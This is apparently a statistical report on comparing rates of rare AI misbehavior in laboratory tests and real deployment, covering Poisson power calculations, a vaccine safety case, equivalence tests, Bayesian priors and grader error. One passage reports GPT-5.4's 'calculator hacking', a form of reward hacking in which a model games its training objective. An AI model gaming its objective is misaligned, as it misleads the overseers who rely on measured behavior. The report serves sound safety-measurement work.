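The formula matches the conditional test when exposures are equal. It gives too few events when the field sample is smaller than the laboratory sample and slightly too many when it is larger. Liu and Hsueh reached a similar conclusion about two related formulas based on the difference between the rates. When the sample sizes differed by a factor of at most 5/3, the exact sample sizes were within three units of the approximate ones in every case they tried.

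Many comparisons of laboratory and field rates are much more unequal than that. In the most extreme case, one rate is known exactly and only the other count varies. Exact Poisson probabilities then give the smallest expected count with at least 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level (own calculation).

| R | Planning formula, either case | Exact laboratory count, field rate known | Exact field count, laboratory rate known |
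|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 47.7 | 40.1 | 56.9 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 12.4 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 4.3 |

When R = 10 and the field rate is known, a laboratory sample with an expected count of 0.557 would have an expected count of 5.57 if the laboratory rate equaled the field rate. A count of zero or one would then occur 2.5% of the time, so the test treats either count as significant. At the true laboratory rate, zero or one occurs 89% of the time, so the power is 89%. With a slightly smaller laboratory sample, only a count of zero would be significant, and power would be at most 69%.

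The formula gives 1.5 because it uses the same relative error for the laboratory count in steps 3 and 4. If the rates were equal, as step 3 assumes, the expected laboratory count would be ten times higher and its relative error smaller by a factor of √10. A very low count would therefore be less likely than the formula implies. The normal approximation to ln X is also poor when the most likely count is zero, which has no logarithm.

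A second formula from Gu and colleagues uses a different standard error for each step. When the field rate is known, it becomes

m_L = (z_α/2 / √R + z_β)² / (ln R)²

For R = 10 it gives 0.40, which is now too low. For R = 2 it gives 10.3, while the exact value is 12.4 (own calculations). Liu and Hsueh add that an approximate power formula for the score test can give a power below the significance level when samples are extremely unbalanced and the rates are low. Adding up the exact probabilities is safer at such counts and takes a few lines of code.

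In the reverse case, the formula underestimates the number of events needed. If the laboratory rate is known and R = 10, it gives 1.5 expected field events, but the exact number is 4.3. If the two rates were equal, the expected field count would be 0.43, and two or more events would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The test therefore requires at least three events, and the expected count must be 4.3 to reach three with 80% probability.

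Observing a given number of events takes fewer field conversations than laboratory trials, because the field rate is higher. At a laboratory rate of 1 in 10,000 and R = 10, an exact calculation gives a requirement of about 5,600 laboratory trials if the field rate is known, or about 4,300 field conversations if the laboratory rate is known. For R = 2, the requirements are 124,000 trials and 113,000 conversations.

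Adversarial tests often produce the reverse case because they provoke many failures. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 1,000 adversarial prompts and the developer predicts a field rate of 30 per 100,000 conversations. Under the planning formula, the developer needs about 18 field events, or 30,000 conversations, to detect a field rate of 60 per 100,000. The exact calculation gives at least 22.5 events, or about 37,500 conversations, even if the developer treats R0 as exact (own calculations), so extra adversarial prompts would hardly reduce the number of conversations needed.

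Exact power rises in jumps and falls between them, because counts are whole numbers. For R = 5 with a known field rate, power is 82% at an expected laboratory count of 1.44, falls to 74% just below 1.75, and jumps to 90% at 1.75. A developer planning near one of these jumps should check the power at the exact number of trials.

### Guaranteed power and approximate power

*Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) gives researchers who count tumors in mice two ways to choose a sample size, one that guarantees the stated power and one that approximates it.

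The guaranteed method uses the conditional test, whose power depends on the total number of events. For 80% power, it splits the target into two equal factors of √0.8, or 89.4%. It first finds the smallest total count at which the conditional test has 89.4% power, then the number of mice needed for an 89.4% chance of reaching that total. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 80%, but true power is higher because the calculation leaves out differences detected at smaller totals.

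The approximate method assumes that the difference between the two average counts follows a normal distribution. The next table compares both methods with the planning formula for equal groups and a one-sided 5% test. In Peña's example, the lower rate is one event per mouse, so the number of mice per group equals the expected number of events in the lower-rate group. The last column is this report's own calculation.

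| R | Power | Guaranteed method | Normal approximation | Planning formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80% | 90 | 61 | 62.7 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 117 | 85 | 86.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 28 | 18 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 90% | 37 | 25 | 26.7 |

Peña acknowledges that the guaranteed method requires more units than necessary. For a ratio of 2 and 90% power, Gu and colleagues found that the conditional test needs an expected count of 27 in the lower-rate group, so the guaranteed method's 37 is more than a third too high. Peña's normal approximation gives a figure slightly too low for that test, and in his simulations it sometimes fell a little short of the stated power. For equal samples, the planning formula is close enough for a first plan.

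All of these methods require a guess at the laboratory rate. Peña notes that without one, no fixed sample size can guarantee useful power, because the power of any good test falls to its significance level as the rates approach zero. One alternative, which he credits to Birnbaum and Lehmann, is to keep sampling until the two groups together contain a set number of events. For a twofold ratio and equal exposures, the planning formula gives a total of about 74 events. Peña considers this approach impractical for mice, which take weeks to observe. It may suit AI tests better, since many trials take only seconds or minutes, but testing for a misbehavior with a rate of one in a million would still use up the budget long before producing that many events.

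### What a clean laboratory test leaves open

When a laboratory test finds no misbehavior in n_L trials, the planning formula cannot be applied to the observed count because it would require dividing by zero. The rule of three still gives the largest field rate consistent with this result, about 3/n_L in a one-sided 5% test. A two-sided 5% test allows only 2.5% in each direction, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n_L.

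| Laboratory trials, no misbehavior | Largest field rate left open, one-sided 5%, per 100,000 | Same, two-sided 5% | Misbehaviors per million conversations at the one-sided limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 | 368 | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 37 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 3 |

These limits assume a known field rate and are somewhat higher if the field count is also uncertain (own calculation). A developer who found no misbehavior in 1,000 test trials could therefore observe a field rate of 250 per 100,000 conversations without the two results contradicting each other. At ten million conversations a day, that rate would produce 25,000 misbehaviors daily.

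### RotaShield: a risk that the trials could not detect

A rare harm from the vaccine RotaShield became clear only after its release. The vaccine targeted rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. US regulators licensed it in August 1998, and its manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999 because it increased the risk of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into another.

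The trials had already found a few cases, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the counts before the problem emerged. CDC (1999) lists five cases among 10,054 infants who received any vaccine of this type and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not significant, and only two of the five infants had received RotaShield itself. The agency's advisory committee judged the association to be "temporal rather than causal" but asked for surveillance after release.

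The observed rates were 50 and 22 per 100,000, a ratio of 2.3. The conditional test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.77. With one case in the placebo group, the result would have been significant only with at least 15 cases in the vaccinated group. Even with no placebo cases, significance would have required at least ten (own calculations).

Later studies put the excess risk at between one in 5,000 and one in 11,000 vaccinated infants, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004), or 0.9 to 2.0 extra cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants. We can calculate the trials' power by assuming a background rate of 51 per 100,000 infants, the annual hospitalization rate in New York before the vaccine. If the excess was one in 5,000, the expected counts were 7.1 in the vaccinated group and 2.4 in the placebo group, and the true ratio was about 1.4.

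A two-sided 5% conditional test had about 2% power, and the less conservative mid-p test would have had about 5%. The minimum detectable ratio was about 5, which corresponds to an excess of roughly one case in 500 infants. The real excess was at least ten times smaller. These calculations, which are this report's own, assume a year of observation per infant and the same risk for all 10,054 infants. A shorter period would have meant fewer background cases and even lower power.

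The first data after the vaccine's release were also inconclusive. By July 1999, doctors and others had sent 15 reports of intussusception to a national reporting system. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated that, with about 1.5 million doses given, 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. Eleven of the reported cases occurred within a week of a dose, in infants vaccinated before June. That count was no higher than expected by chance, but CDC was concerned because such systems receive reports of only some cases.

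An early study of a California health plan found three cases among 9,802 vaccinated infants. The age-adjusted relative risk was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 7.7. CDC wrote that neither this study nor a similar one in Minnesota had adequate power, but it still recommended postponing vaccination because all three sources of data suggested an increased risk.

Two larger studies then confirmed the risk. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who did not. This case-control design is efficient for rare harms because it starts with known cases, so researchers don't have to follow hundreds of thousands of healthy infants to find them. Vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to have intussusception three to seven days after the first dose (95% interval 12.6 to 110.1). The other study covered 463,277 children, of whom 56,253 had received RotaShield, and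 found a 30-fold increase over the same days.

The ratio was so large because the studies looked at the days when the extra cases occurred. The two groups differed much less over the whole study period. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, the report of the case-control study, found that 17.2% of the infants with intussusception had received the vaccine, compared with 12.8% of the controls.

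A narrower period also reduces the sample a trial needs. The following figures assume equal groups, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power (own calculation). They are rough because they apply the planning formula to small counts.

| Period counted for each infant | Infants per group, excess of 1 in 5,000 | Infants per group, excess of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A full year | 240,000 | 880,000 |
| The week after each of three doses | 71,000 | 150,000 |

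Both rows have the same number of excess cases, but the shorter period leaves out most of the background cases. A developer can similarly gain power when studying an AI model by counting only situations where the misbehavior is possible. If a failure occurs only in long agent runs, including millions of short conversations makes the ratio harder to detect, because they add background events or exposure without any events.

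RotaShield also changed the size of the next trial. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck planned its study of RotaShield's successor, RotaTeq, around intussusception. Merck planned to enroll at least 60,000 infants and ultimately enrolled about 70,000. Even so, only eight cases were expected across both groups if the vaccine was safe.

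A monitoring board could stop the study early if too many cases occurred among vaccinated infants. Heyse and colleagues estimated the study's power by simulating 10,000 sequences of cases for each level of risk. If RotaTeq had carried the same pattern of risk as RotaShield, the study would have had an 85% to 91% chance of reaching a stopping boundary, depending on which CDC estimates they used. If the vaccine had added no risk, the chance would have been 6%.

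The trial found no sign of such a risk. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases within 42 days of a dose among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 given a placebo. But according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, surveillance in several countries later found one to six excess cases per 100,000 infants who received RotaTeq or a similar vaccine, Rotarix. At that rate, a vaccinated group of 34,035 would have only 0.3 to 2.0 extra cases (own calculation).

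## Equivalence tests: showing that two rates agree

The RotaTeq trial found six cases of intussusception in one group and five in the other. Those counts are almost equal, but the exact 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.37 to 4.0 (own calculation), so the trial could not rule out a threefold increase. Showing that two rates agree requires an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the rates differ by more than a stated amount.

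### Why "no significant difference" does not show agreement

Suppose a developer finds one misbehavior in 1,000 laboratory trials and one in 1,000 field conversations. The observed rates are identical, so every difference test described so far gives a p-value of 1, but the exact 90% interval for R runs from 0.026 to 38. If the true rates were 1 and 5 per 1,000, a test with samples of this size would miss the difference about 80% of the time (own calculations, conditional test).

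*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mistake in science. Several large replication projects counted a replication as a success when neither it nor the original study found a significant effect. Researchers can almost always achieve this by keeping their samples small enough. A developer who wants to report that field behavior matches the tests has the same incentive to collect little data.

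Claims of equivalence without a proper test are common in AI. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed language model (a smaller or less precise copy) performed as well as the original. None came with a limit, stated in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Singh considers the claims unsupported by the reported evidence but does not call any of them false.

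### Two one-sided tests

The standard method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting its limits by the smallest effect that would matter. For a rate ratio, the limits are 1/M and M, where M is the equivalence margin. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose M before seeing the counts.
2. Test the null hypothesis that R is 1/M or lower, with a one-sided 5% test.
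3. Test the null hypothesis that R is M or higher, with another one-sided 5% test.
4. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject.

With S as the standard error of ln R̂, the two test statistics are

z_low = (ln R̂ + ln M) / S and z_high = (ln M − ln R̂) / S

and both must exceed 1.645. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for R to lie between 1/M and M. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. Running two tests does not double the probability of a false claim, because R cannot be below 1/M and above M at once.

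Drug regulators are stricter. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error rate on each side.

Perktold's *Statistics and inference for one and two sample Poisson rates* works through an example in the statsmodels library. One sample has 200 events in an exposure of 1,000 and the other has 450 in 2,000, a rate ratio of 0.89. With M = 1.25, the test against the upper limit rejects (p = 0.00003), but the test against the lower limit of 0.8 does not (p = 0.107). Equivalence requires both tests to reject, so the data do not show it. They do not show a difference either, since an ordinary two-sided test gives p = 0.17. The 90% interval runs from 0.77 to 1.02, so M = 1.3 would have been just wide enough (own calculations). An analyst who picked the margin after seeing the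 data could therefore have reported equivalence.

A difference test and an equivalence test can give any combination of results. The next table is for equal exposures and M = 1.5 (own calculation, using an exact interval in the first row and log-ratio intervals in the others).

| Laboratory events | Field events | 90% interval for R | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
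| 1 | 1 | 0.026 to 38 | No | No |
| 100 | 110 | 0.88 to 1.38 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1,150 | 1.07 to 1.23 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 60 | 1.96 to 4.59 | Yes | No |

In the third row, the field rate is almost certainly higher, but by less than the margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores, likewise found a statistically significant change that was within its margin of two percentage points.

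### The one-sided version: non-inferiority

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to keep in use may not mind if the field rate is lower than the laboratory rate. The developer can drop the test against 1/M and show only that the field rate is less than M times the laboratory rate. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and it succeeds if the upper end of the 90% interval for R is below M. The EMA calls the medical counterpart "non-inferior safety", meaning that a new treatment does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount.

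The two-sided version is better for judging whether the laboratory test predicts field behavior. If the laboratory test gives a rate five times too high, a developer who relies on it may delay a harmless model or spend effort on the wrong problem.

### Sample sizes when the rates are equal

An equivalence test needs enough events to make the interval narrow. For a true ratio of 1, the required number follows from the standard error S already derived:

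1. ln R̂ varies around zero with standard deviation S.
2. The test declares equivalence if ln R̂ is within ln M − 1.645 S of zero, in either direction.
3. For 80% power, ln R̂ may fall outside this range 20% of the time. The range is symmetrical, so that is 10% at each end, and the corresponding normal value is 1.28.
4. Therefore ln M = (1.645 + 1.28) × S, or 2.93 S.

Squaring both sides and substituting for S gives

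1/m_L + 1/m_F = (ln M)² / 8.56

With equal exposures, both samples have the same expected count, which must be 17.1 / (ln M)². The non-inferiority test has only one limit to meet, so it uses 0.84 instead of 1.28 and needs 12.4 / (ln M)² expected events per sample. The table gives expected events per sample at 80% power (own calculation).

| M | Equivalence, equal exposures | Non-inferiority, equal exposures | Equivalence, unlimited field data: laboratory events | Trials per sample for equivalence at 1 in 10,000, equal exposures |
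|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 344 | 248 | 172 | 3.44 million |
| 1.5 | 104 | 75 | 52 | 1.04 million |
| 2 | 36 | 26 | 18 | 356,000 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 142,000 |

At EMA's 2.5% level, the figures for M = 2 rise from 36 to 44 for equivalence and from 26 to 33 for non-inferiority.

Planning formulas often go wrong at step 3. Singh uses 0.84 for a two-sided equivalence test with a true difference of zero, but 0.84 leaves a 20% chance of failure at each end, so the power is 60%, not the stated 80%. In Singh's main example, two compressed versions of a model disagreed on 17.66% of 1,000 math problems. That was too few problems to show equivalence within two percentage points. Singh calculates that this would take 2,730 problems; with 1.28 in place of 0.84, the formula gives about 3,780 (own calculation).

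*Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (Tang, 2017) gives an example for repeated medical events whose counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. With a margin of 1.3, equal rates and a 2.5% error on each side, a non-inferiority trial needs 928 patients and an equivalence trial needs 1,242, or 33.8% more. With a 5% error on each side, the equivalence trial needs 38.5% more patients than the non-inferiority trial (own calculation).

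### When the true ratio is not exactly 1

Laboratory and field rates are unlikely to be exactly equal, even when the laboratory test works well. A true ratio R closer to M leaves less room for random error. The next table gives the expected number of laboratory events an equivalence test needs for 80% power with equal exposures. The expected number of field events is R times as large (own calculation).

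| True R | M = 1.25 | M = 1.5 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 344 | 104 | 36 |
| 1.1 | 722 | 126 | 37 |
| 1.2 | 6,800 | 228 | 44 |
| 1.25 | Impossible | 335 | 50 |
| 1.5 | Impossible | Impossible | 125 |

If the true ratio equals M, the test has only a 5% chance of declaring equivalence, however much data the developer collects. Singh similarly notes that, for differences in accuracy, the required sample grows without bound as the true difference approaches the margin. A developer who plans for a ratio of exactly 1 will therefore often get an inconclusive result. With M = 1.5, planning for a true ratio of 1.2 rather than 1 more than doubles the number of laboratory trials required.

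The sample size needed for the one-sided version, a non-inferiority test, depends on the direction of the true difference. In Tang's example, a true ratio of 1.05 raises the non-inferiority sample from 928 to 1,384 patients, while a ratio of 0.952 lowers it to 668. An equivalence trial needs more than 1,400 at either ratio. If the true field rate is 20% below the laboratory rate, a developer with M = 2 and equal exposures needs 17 expected laboratory events for non-inferiority and 63 for equivalence (own calculation).

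### Exact methods

The formulas above treat ln R̂ as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation when counts are small. The conditional test avoids this approximation. For the upper limit, the analyst sets R0 = M and concludes that the field rate is less than M times the laboratory rate if the laboratory count is improbably high. For the lower limit, the analyst sets R0 = 1/M and checks whether the laboratory count is improbably low.

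With equal exposures and M = 2, the laboratory's expected share of the events is 1/3 at the upper limit. If each sample contains 15 events, the probability of 15 or more laboratory events out of 30 is 0.043, so the test shows equivalence. With 14 in each, the probability is 0.0503 and the test narrowly fails to show it. The log-ratio interval and the mid-p test would both show equivalence with 12 events in each sample (own calculations). With fewer than 12 in each, none of these methods can show equivalence within a factor of two, even if the observed rates are identical.

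The sample sizes that Gu and colleagues calculated for other null ratios also apply to non-inferiority tests. The table gives the expected number of laboratory events needed for 90% power in a one-sided 5% test when the true ratio is 1.

| Margin and exposures | Log-ratio formula | Conditional test | Mid-p test |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 2, equal exposures | 35 | 40 | 37 |
| M = 2, field exposure twice as large | 26.5 | 32.5 | 31 |
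| M = 4, equal exposures | 9 | 12 | 11 |

When exposures and rates are equal, 90% power for each one-sided test gives 80% power for the pair. An exact equivalence test at M = 2 therefore needs about 40 events per sample, compared with 36 from the formula. The formula also slightly underestimated the events needed for its own log-ratio test. In simulations by Gu and colleagues, that test had 88.6% power with 35 events, instead of 90%, and 85.8% with the nine events at M = 4.

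The unconditional approach described earlier for proportions also works for Poisson counts with R0 = M. It keeps the error rate at or below 5% but takes more computing.

### Zero counts and margins on the absolute difference

When the laboratory and field counts are both zero, they contain no information about R, so its interval runs from zero to infinity. Such counts cannot show that R is close to 1, however many trials without misbehavior the developer runs.

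Some software hides this problem by adding a small number to the counts. Williams and colleagues add half an event to each count and one to each number of conversations, which keeps their ratios finite. That is reasonable for summarizing prediction errors, but when both counts are zero, the adjusted ratio depends only on the sample sizes and is meaningless as evidence of agreement. It is exactly 1 for samples of equal size, and 0.05 for 10,000 laboratory trials and 200,000 conversations (own calculations).

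If the field sample has no events and the exposures are equal, three laboratory events are enough to show that R is below 2, because the probability that all three would occur in the laboratory if R were 2 is (1/3)³, or 0.037. But if the laboratory sample has no events, R has no upper limit, so neither an equivalence test nor a non-inferiority test can succeed.

Alternatively, the developer can set a margin Δ on the absolute difference between the rates, such as 10 per 100,000, and show that the field rate minus the laboratory rate lies between −Δ and Δ. If both samples are clean, the rule of three gives upper limits of about 3/n_F for the field rate and 3/n_L for the laboratory rate. Neither rate can exceed the other by more than its own upper limit, so the developer can claim equivalence if both limits are below Δ. For Δ = 10 per 100,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean trials in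 each sample. If the true rate is 1 per 100,000 in both places, the chance that both samples are clean is 55% (own calculations).

When events do occur, a normal approximation gives the number of trials per sample as 17.1 × p / Δ², where p is the shared rate. At 20 per 100,000 and Δ = 10 per 100,000, this is about 343,000 trials (own calculation). A rarer misbehavior needs fewer trials under a fixed absolute margin but more under a fixed ratio. When the two rates are similar, Tang shows that the margins correspond approximately as

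Δ = r × ln M

where r is the geometric mean of the two rates. At 20 per 100,000, M = 2 corresponds to about 14 per 100,000. In Tang's simulations, the test of the ratio controlled false claims slightly better, with a worst error rate of 2.81% against 2.97% for the test of the difference, where the target was 2.5%.

An absolute margin can hide a large relative change. A laboratory rate of 0.1 per 100,000 and a field rate of 9 per 100,000 agree within a margin of 10 per 100,000, although the field rate is 90 times higher. *Safety Under Scaffolding* notes that two percentage points mean something different at a baseline of 98% than at 70%. The problem is much worse for rare misbehaviors, where rates of 1 and 1,000 per 100,000 would agree within a two-point margin.

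### Choosing the margin

EMA's earlier guideline, from 2005, required both clinical and statistical justification for each margin and offered no single rule that covered every situation. AI developers could base a margin on harm, a decision or past prediction error.

A developer can base the margin on harm by deciding how many extra misbehaviors it would accept. If the laboratory rate is 20 per 100,000 and the model has ten million conversations a day, the expected number of misbehaviors is 2,000 a day. A developer who could handle 3,000 would set M = 1.5. The acceptable increase might be much smaller for severe misbehaviors, but these are often the rarest, and testing a margin close to 1 may take more trials than the developer can run.

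The margin can also come from a decision that depends on the result. If the developer would add a filter once the field rate passed 60 per 100,000, then M = 3 for the same laboratory rate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* takes this approach and describes its two-point margin as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

The third option is to base the margin on the known error of the prediction method. Williams and colleagues found that their simulated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use. A margin of 2 would therefore reject many predictions that are no worse than usual, while a margin of 5 would reject only unusually poor ones. GPT-5.4's rate of "calculator hacking" would fail even the wider margin, since the simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking,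 in which a model games its training objective. Williams and colleagues estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had fully reproduced the real environment. But a margin based on past error reflects what a method can achieve and may be much too wide to protect users.

Poor measurement raises the risk of a false claim of equivalence, even with a suitable margin. EMA warns that careless methods make two treatments look more alike than they are. In a test for a difference, the same carelessness usually makes a real difference harder to find.

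### The objection that any margin is arbitrary

No fact about the world makes M = 2 right and M = 2.2 wrong, and a developer can pass an equivalence test by choosing a generous margin. But reporting "no significant difference" instead does not avoid the choice, because that result has a margin too. It is roughly the minimum detectable ratio, which depends on how much data the developer happened to collect. When the margin is stated, readers can at least see the choice and dispute it.

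Researchers can also show how much their conclusion depends on the margin by testing more than one. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five percentage points to compare eight models, and also gives results for margins of three and seven points. The five-point margin is small compared with the 30 to 48 points that separate these models from another group.

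Another answer is to report the smallest margin that the data would support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this, but calls the results exclusion bounds rather than equivalence, because the margins come from the data. For the opening case, with 2 laboratory events and 90 field events, the exact 90% interval for the ratio of the field rate to the laboratory rate runs from 0.70 to 12.8 (own calculation). The data exclude a field rate more than about 13 times the laboratory rate, but few readers would accept so wide a margin as agreement.

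A developer can still choose a lenient margin and defend it badly. If the developer publishes the margin before the field data arrive and the full interval afterwards, outsiders can apply a stricter margin.

### A Bayesian alternative

Bayesian analysis directly gives the probability that R lies within the margin. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends Bayesian intervals alongside equivalence tests for showing that a meaningful effect is absent. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and combines it with the counts to obtain a posterior distribution.

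For Poisson counts, a gamma distribution is a convenient prior for each rate. Its two parameters, a and b, act like a events already seen in b earlier trials. After x events in n new trials, the posterior is

rate ~ Gamma(a + x, b + n)

If both samples have the same exposure and prior, W = R / (1 + R) follows a beta distribution with parameters a + x_F and a + x_L. R lies between 1/2 and 2 when W lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so any statistics program can calculate the probability of equivalence at M = 2.

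The table shows this probability for three priors (own calculation). The half-event prior is the Jeffreys prior, a common default. The one-event prior is flat, meaning it treats all rates as equally plausible. The ten-event prior could come from an earlier model that misbehaved equally often in both settings.

| Laboratory and field events | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 33% | 87% |
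| 1 and 1 | 42% | 48% | 89% |
| 10 and 10 | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| 40 and 40 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

When neither sample contains any events, the probability that the rates agree comes entirely from the prior. A developer who assumed from the start that the new model would resemble the old one could then report an 87% probability of agreement. Once each sample has 40 events, the choice of prior hardly matters. An exact equivalence test also needs about 40 events in each sample for 80% power.

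Even the choice between the two default priors can change the result. In the opening case, the probability that R lies between 1/2 and 2 is about 48% with the Jeffreys prior and about 60% with the flat one (own calculation). The priors differ by only half an event, but that matters when the laboratory sample contains only two events. A developer who reports a posterior probability from counts this small should give it for several priors, including one that a skeptical reader would choose.

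## Grader error, clustering, many categories and repeated looks

The minimum detectable ratios so far assume a grader that never makes mistakes, independent events, stable rates, and one test of one category. Real comparisons violate all of these assumptions. Most violations raise the minimum detectable ratio, and some also make equal rates look different.

### Grader error

A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of real misbehaviors that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true rate of misbehavior is p, the rate of flags is

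q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels daily samples of posts. The paper points out that false positives matter far more than missed cases when violations are rare. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. Low sensitivity reduces both rates by the same factor, so it cancels out of R and only increases the number of trials needed. Unreported incidents have a similar effect if the reported share is the same in both settings.

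Suppose the true rates are 1 per 100,000 in the laboratory and 10 per 100,000 in the field, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.8. At a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000, the grader flags 10.8 per 100,000 laboratory trials and 18 per 100,000 field conversations, so the tenfold gap appears as a ratio of about 1.7. The table shows how the false-positive rate affects the sample needed to detect this gap with 80% power (own calculation, using the conditional test in the first row and the planning formula in the others).

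| False positives per 100,000 | Laboratory flags per 100,000 | Field flags per 100,000 | Ratio of flag rates | Trials needed in each setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 10 | 136,000 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 18.0 | 1.67 | 446,000 |
| 100 | 100.8 | 108.0 | 1.07 | 3.2 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000.8 | 1,007.9 | 1.007 | 31 million |

With a perfect grader, the study would need about 110,000 trials in each setting, so the grader in the second row roughly quadruples the required sample. The grader in the last row has a false-positive rate of 1%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 automated graders at the education company MagicSchool, warns that a 1% rate is enough for false positives to outnumber real failures once those failures become rare.

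The effect on the minimum detectable ratio has a simple form. Let φ be the number of false flags for each correct flag in the laboratory, or roughly f / (s × p). If the samples can detect a ratio of R_flag between the two flag rates, the smallest true ratio they can detect is

R = 1 + (1 + φ) × (R_flag − 1)

In the example, φ is 12.5, so samples large enough to detect a 1.5-fold difference in flags would detect only a true ratio of 7.75 or more (own calculation).

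If the grader makes errors at the same rates in both settings, equal true rates still produce equal flag rates. A test of R = 1 on the raw flags therefore keeps its usual false alarm rate but has less power. An equivalence test is less safe because grader errors can hide a real difference. With enough data and a margin of M = 2, the two flag rates in the example would pass the test, although the true rates differ by a factor of ten.

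### Correcting for grader error

A developer can estimate s and f by having people label a subsample of outputs that the grader has also scored. Rearranging the formula for q, and ignoring sampling error, then gives the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for it that includes the uncertainty from the hand labels. In the notation used here, the variance behind that interval is approximately

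Var(p̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n_0 + p² × s(1 − s)/n_1] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of outputs the grader scored, n_0 is the number of hand-labeled acceptable outputs and n_1 is the number of hand-labeled misbehaviors. For a rare misbehavior, p² is tiny and the term with n_0 matters much more. Dobi and colleagues therefore base the size of their hand-labeled samples on the number of acceptable posts.

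That number can be impractically large. With 10,000 hand-labeled acceptable outputs and a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000, the developer would expect to find one false positive. The standard error in the corrected rate would then be 12.5 per 100,000, which is larger than either true rate. Making the uncertainty from hand labels as small as the sampling error in 446,000 laboratory trials would take about 413,000 labels (own calculations), and a developer who could label that many outputs by hand would have little need for the grader.

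With few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies it to a grader that checks whether recommended products exist in a catalog. For one catalog, the estimate of specificity (1 − f) was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Having people check only the flagged outputs takes much less work. It removes false positives directly, so the developer needs only about 136,000 trials in each setting, as in the first row of the table. Those samples would contain about 39 flags to check (own calculation). The corrected rates would still be too low because they leave out misbehaviors the grader missed, but their ratio would be right if the grader's sensitivity were the same in both settings.

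Human labels contain errors too. Dobi and colleagues found that the majority vote of three professional reviewers matched expert labels better than a single reviewer did, by about three points on a combined accuracy score. They also found that most false positives in their data are borderline cases and few are harmless posts, so two careful reviewers could disagree about many of them.

### A grader that performs differently in the two settings

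If a grader performs differently in the laboratory and the field, it can create an apparent difference between equal rates or hide a real one. Suppose the true rate is 1 per 100,000 and the grader's sensitivity is 0.8 in both settings, but its false-positive rate is 10 per 100,000 in the laboratory and 15 per 100,000 in the field. The flag rates would be 10.8 and 15.8 per 100,000, a ratio of about 1.5. More data would make this false difference more statistically significant.

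If the true field rate were ten times the laboratory rate but the grader made only 2.8 false positives per 100,000 in the field, both flag rates would be 10.8 per 100,000, hiding the tenfold gap. Such small changes in a grader are very hard to detect. Distinguishing false-positive rates of 10 and 15 per 100,000 would take about 800,000 hand-labeled acceptable outputs from each setting, according to the planning formula (own calculations).

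*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates the problem using two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, which answered biology questions from a public benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but the grader was much better at assessing Qwen's answers (s − f = 0.38) than Gemma's (s − f = 0.09).

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points | 95% interval |
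|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
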